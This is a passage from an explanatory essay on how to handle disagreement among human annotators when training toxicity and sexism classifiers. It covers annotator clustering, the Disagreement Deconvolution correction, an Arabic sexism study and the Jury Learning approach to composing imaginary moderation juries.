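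The evidence that this method predicts the majority's verdict better is therefore modest. The method has a clearer advantage, which is that it combines the annotators' judgements only after the model has predicted each one. A newspaper with 18 predictions for each comment can change how it combines them, for example by requiring two-thirds of them to agree instead of half, without training a new model.

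### Annotators with few labels

One way to handle annotators who supplied few labels is to group them with others who label similarly. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled, using kappa where each text had a single label. They sorted the annotators into clusters, usually three, took the majority label within each cluster, and trained one head per cluster. The method needs no information about the annotators' age, race or politics.

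Their data show why individual heads can fail. Eleven people labelled the sentiment of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, but one supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Clustering reduced this imbalance but did not remove it, since the three clusters had 9,736, 8,208 and 1,266 labels.

Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, but they could compare clusters of annotators with individual annotators on only 15 of the datasets. In most of the others, the same few people had labelled everything, so each person already formed a cluster. With a shared encoder, the clustered models scored higher than majority-trained models on all 15 datasets and higher than models with a separate head for each annotator on 11.

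Some of the largest gains are weak evidence for keeping disagreement, because the majority-trained models seem to have learned almost nothing. On the Pidgin tweets, the majority-trained model's average F1 across the three kinds of sentiment was 23.5, compared with 62.5 for the clustered model. About 55% of those tweets were negative, so a program that called every tweet negative would score about 24. On Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-trained model scored 26.5, exactly what a program would score by calling everything neutral. The gains on several other datasets were only a few points.

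Clustering also brings back majority voting within each cluster, so an annotator who sees an insult that the others miss is outvoted.

### How much disagreement is error

A model trained on every annotator's labels also learns from careless ones. Abercrombie and colleagues found that crowdworkers often contradict their own earlier answers. If the two annotators who defended the comment about the councillor had clicked the wrong button, the newspaper would have no reason to preserve their labels.

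Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to correct for such slips. They wanted to compare a model's decisions with each annotator's usual answer, meaning the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. Suppose any single answer differs from the usual one with probability *f*. Two answers from the same person then differ with probability 2f(1 − f), which researchers can measure by asking some questions twice. If *q* is the share of answers that are yes, the share of people whose usual answer is yes is

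(q − f) / (1 − 2f)

If 80% of the newspaper's annotators flag a comment, and annotators contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions, then f is 0.1 and the corrected share is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 87.5%. Some of the apparent dissent was noise, and one person in eight actually disagrees, rather than one in five.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million comments released by Jigsaw, which included about 100,000 repeated ratings. They tested a popular classifier and a hypothetical one that always gives the majority's answer. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

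| | Tested on majority labels | Tested on corrected individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Real classifier, ranking score | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Real classifier, recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |
| Perfect majority predictor, ranking score | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| Perfect majority predictor, recall | 1.000 | 0.494 |

The last figure means that even a classifier that always matches the majority would catch only about half of the cases in which an annotator considers a comment toxic, because the other half come from annotators who were outvoted. On photographs of everyday objects, by contrast, a perfect majority predictor matched 91.1% of individual labels after correction.

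The imaginary classifier only answers yes or no, so its ranking score of 0.734 is not quite the maximum. A classifier that gave each comment the true share of objectors could rank comments better. But as Gordon and colleagues point out, a website that must either remove a comment or leave it up will still displease somebody.

The correction is approximate. The researchers checked it on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times, which gave a good idea of those people's usual answers. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between the perfect majority predictor's measured accuracy and its accuracy against those usual answers. It also removes only random slips. An annotator who never notices the sarcasm in "Whatever you say, boss" gives a perfectly stable answer, so the method treats the misreading as an opinion, and a model with an output head for that person would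 learn to misread sarcasm too.

Careful annotators still disagree. For a study of sexism, Bazaid and Zubiaga had nine people label YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, with three native speakers for each dialect. The annotators had detailed guidelines, averaged 98.3% on hidden test items with clear answers, and matched their own earlier labels 93.4% of the time, but they disagreed on 34.1% of the 6,731 comments. The hidden items were easy, so high scores on them don't rule out mistakes on harder comments, but inattention is unlikely to explain disagreement on a third of the data.

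### Predicting which comments divide people

Bazaid and Zubiaga used these labels to compare three ways of training the same Arabic language models: on the majority's labels, on soft labels, and with one head per annotator. They measured how often the models matched the majority, and how far the predicted share of "sexist" votes was from the real one:

distance = 2 |real share − predicted share|

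The Learning with Disagreements competition used the same distance in its third edition, in 2025. It also scores how accurately systems predict each annotator's label. A system can therefore get credit for predicting a dissenting vote, which a test against the majority label would count as an error.

Keeping the annotators' disagreement made no clear difference to how well the models matched the majority in any of 16 comparisons. The average distance fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with individual heads. However, the change was statistically clear in only five comparisons, and in one of those the distance increased.

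Soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgements on comments that had divided them, and moved predictions further away on unanimous ones. A model that became less confident on every comment would show the same pattern. For example, a model might lower its predicted probability that a comment is sexist from 0.9 to 0.8. If two of three annotators called the comment sexist, the distance, summed over both labels, falls from 0.47 to 0.27, but if all three did, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

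None of the models could reliably identify contested comments. The best had a ranking score of 0.672, while a simple program based only on which words a comment contained scored about 0.6. Prompting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to estimate how many of three annotators had said yes did no better than that program on most test sets.

One of the more attractive uses of individual labels is to choose which posts to send to human moderators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested this after finding that when their model's 18 heads disagreed, real annotators tended to disagree too, and the final label was more likely to be wrong. The Arabic results undermine this use, though the difference in data may explain why they were less encouraging. The majority labelled only about 9% of the Gab posts in the earlier study hateful, so many posts were probably easy to recognise as uncontroversial. Bazaid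 and Zubiaga took their Arabic comments from videos on gender-related topics and deliberately included more that looked sexist.

Three votes are also a poor measure of whether a comment divides a community. If 40% of people would call a comment sexist, three people chosen at random will all agree about it 28% of the time (0.4³ + 0.6³). In those cases, a model that correctly predicted disagreement would be marked wrong.

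The remedy is to ask many more people about each item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues did this in the DICES dataset (2023), in which many raters from varied groups judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. Because the raters saw the same conversations, researchers can compare groups without worrying that one was given worse conversations. This design is expensive. The newspaper's 50,000 ratings cover 10,000 comments with five annotators each, but would cover only 500 with a hundred each. With a hundred annotators, the estimated share who object to a comment would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, but for a subgroup of ten it would still be off by about 15. Such a dataset is therefore more useful for testing a model than for training one.

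Keeping annotators' labels separate can make a test more informative, even when there are only three per comment. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra and the best model trained on majority labels had similar overall scores (0.799 and 0.771), but most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that it had wrongly flagged as sexist and the trained models had not. Thirty-five gave religious or modesty advice, such as that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those not sexist. The errors they examined also included 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled not sexist, and in 14 of those cases one annotator had disagreed. A score based on majority labels counts these 23 and 14 errors the same, even though GPT-5.6 Terra's label matched no annotator's on the 23 and one annotator's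 on the 14.

### Choosing a jury

A moderator who has a predicted share or a set of predicted votes must still decide what to do. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this last step an explicit choice. A website's operator chooses who sits on an imaginary jury, and the system predicts how that jury would vote.

The researchers used the ratings behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. Five people rated each comment, and they disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. Most participants rated only about 20 comments, too few to train a head for each person. The researchers instead represented each person by a short list of numbers, as a film service might represent a customer's tastes. A neural network predicts the person's rating from that list and similar lists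 for the comment and the person's groups. The Los Angeles model of individual annotators' ratings has a similar aim, but it receives its description of the annotator in a prompt.

To judge a comment, the operator specifies the makeup of a jury of, say, twelve annotators by characteristics such as gender, race, age or politics. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition, then reports the median result and how many juries would have decided differently. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse the decision.

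Eighteen moderators of online communities tried composing juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and changed 14% of the system's decisions. The choice of jury therefore matters, but there is no answer key to check whether the new decisions were better. The predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction.

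In the earlier example, strict annotators flag a sarcastic comment 80% of the time and lenient ones 20% of the time. On a jury of six strict and six lenient members, an average of 50% vote to flag it. Replacing one lenient member with a strict one raises the average to (7 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) / 12, or 55%, and the comment is flagged. Replacing one strict member with a lenient one instead lowers it to 45%, and the comment stays up.

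Critics object that filling jury seats by race or gender treats members of a group as interchangeable. *Jury Learning* anticipates this by predicting individuals' ratings and showing the operator how much people in the same group differ. This is a good reply for annotators with many labels, but someone who rated 20 comments has revealed little about their own views, so the prediction may depend heavily on their groups. Xu and Jurgens warn that predictions based on broad categories or sparse data may reflect stereotypes. Another reason for caution is that Orlikowski and colleagues found that real demographic groups improved predictions no more than random ones did. Shuffling jury members' group labels would allow a similar comparison and show how much those labels contribute.

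Deciding who should sit on the jury is harder. The newspaper could match the jury to its readership, because readers share the comment section. It could give extra seats to people who are often targets of abuse, since they bear most of the harm and may recognise it sooner. Or it could favour people who write comments, because theirs are the comments that will be removed. Each choice rests on a different view of what moderation is for, and collecting more annotations can't establish which view is right.

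*Jury Learning* gives the example of a news-sharing site that reserves four of twelve jury seats for the group an article concerns, such as women for an article on women's rights. The rule is less clear when an article or comment concerns more than one group. For an article about traffic stops, the seats could go to police officers or to the drivers they stop, and for a comment insulting a councillor, they could go to politicians or to voters. The site can also select jurors only by characteristics that the dataset records, so it cannot reserve a seat for a councillor if nobody asked the annotators whether they had held public office.

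In VentureBeat's *Stanford researchers propose jury learning as a way to mitigate bias*, Gordon also acknowledged the risk that a malicious or careless developer could compose a jury that leaves out underrepresented people. He replied that developers already make such choices, usually without noticing, and that a jury makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, but the people affected by the decisions benefit only if the website publishes the jury's composition. Even then, someone whose comment was removed would learn less than they would from a written rule, because they would know whose predicted reactions counted but not what to write differently next time.

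The word "jury" may also make the system seem more authoritative than it is. Real jurors hear the case, argue with each other and can change their minds, but the annotators modelled here never see the comment being judged. They may also not want to be used as jurors. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that modelling an individual annotator's views on a subject as sensitive as hate speech can threaten that person's privacy, especially when there are few annotators. They also warn that a developer who only wants to predict the majority label better could drop the heads whose predictions differ most from it, which would exclude minority views more thoroughly than an ordinary majority vote.
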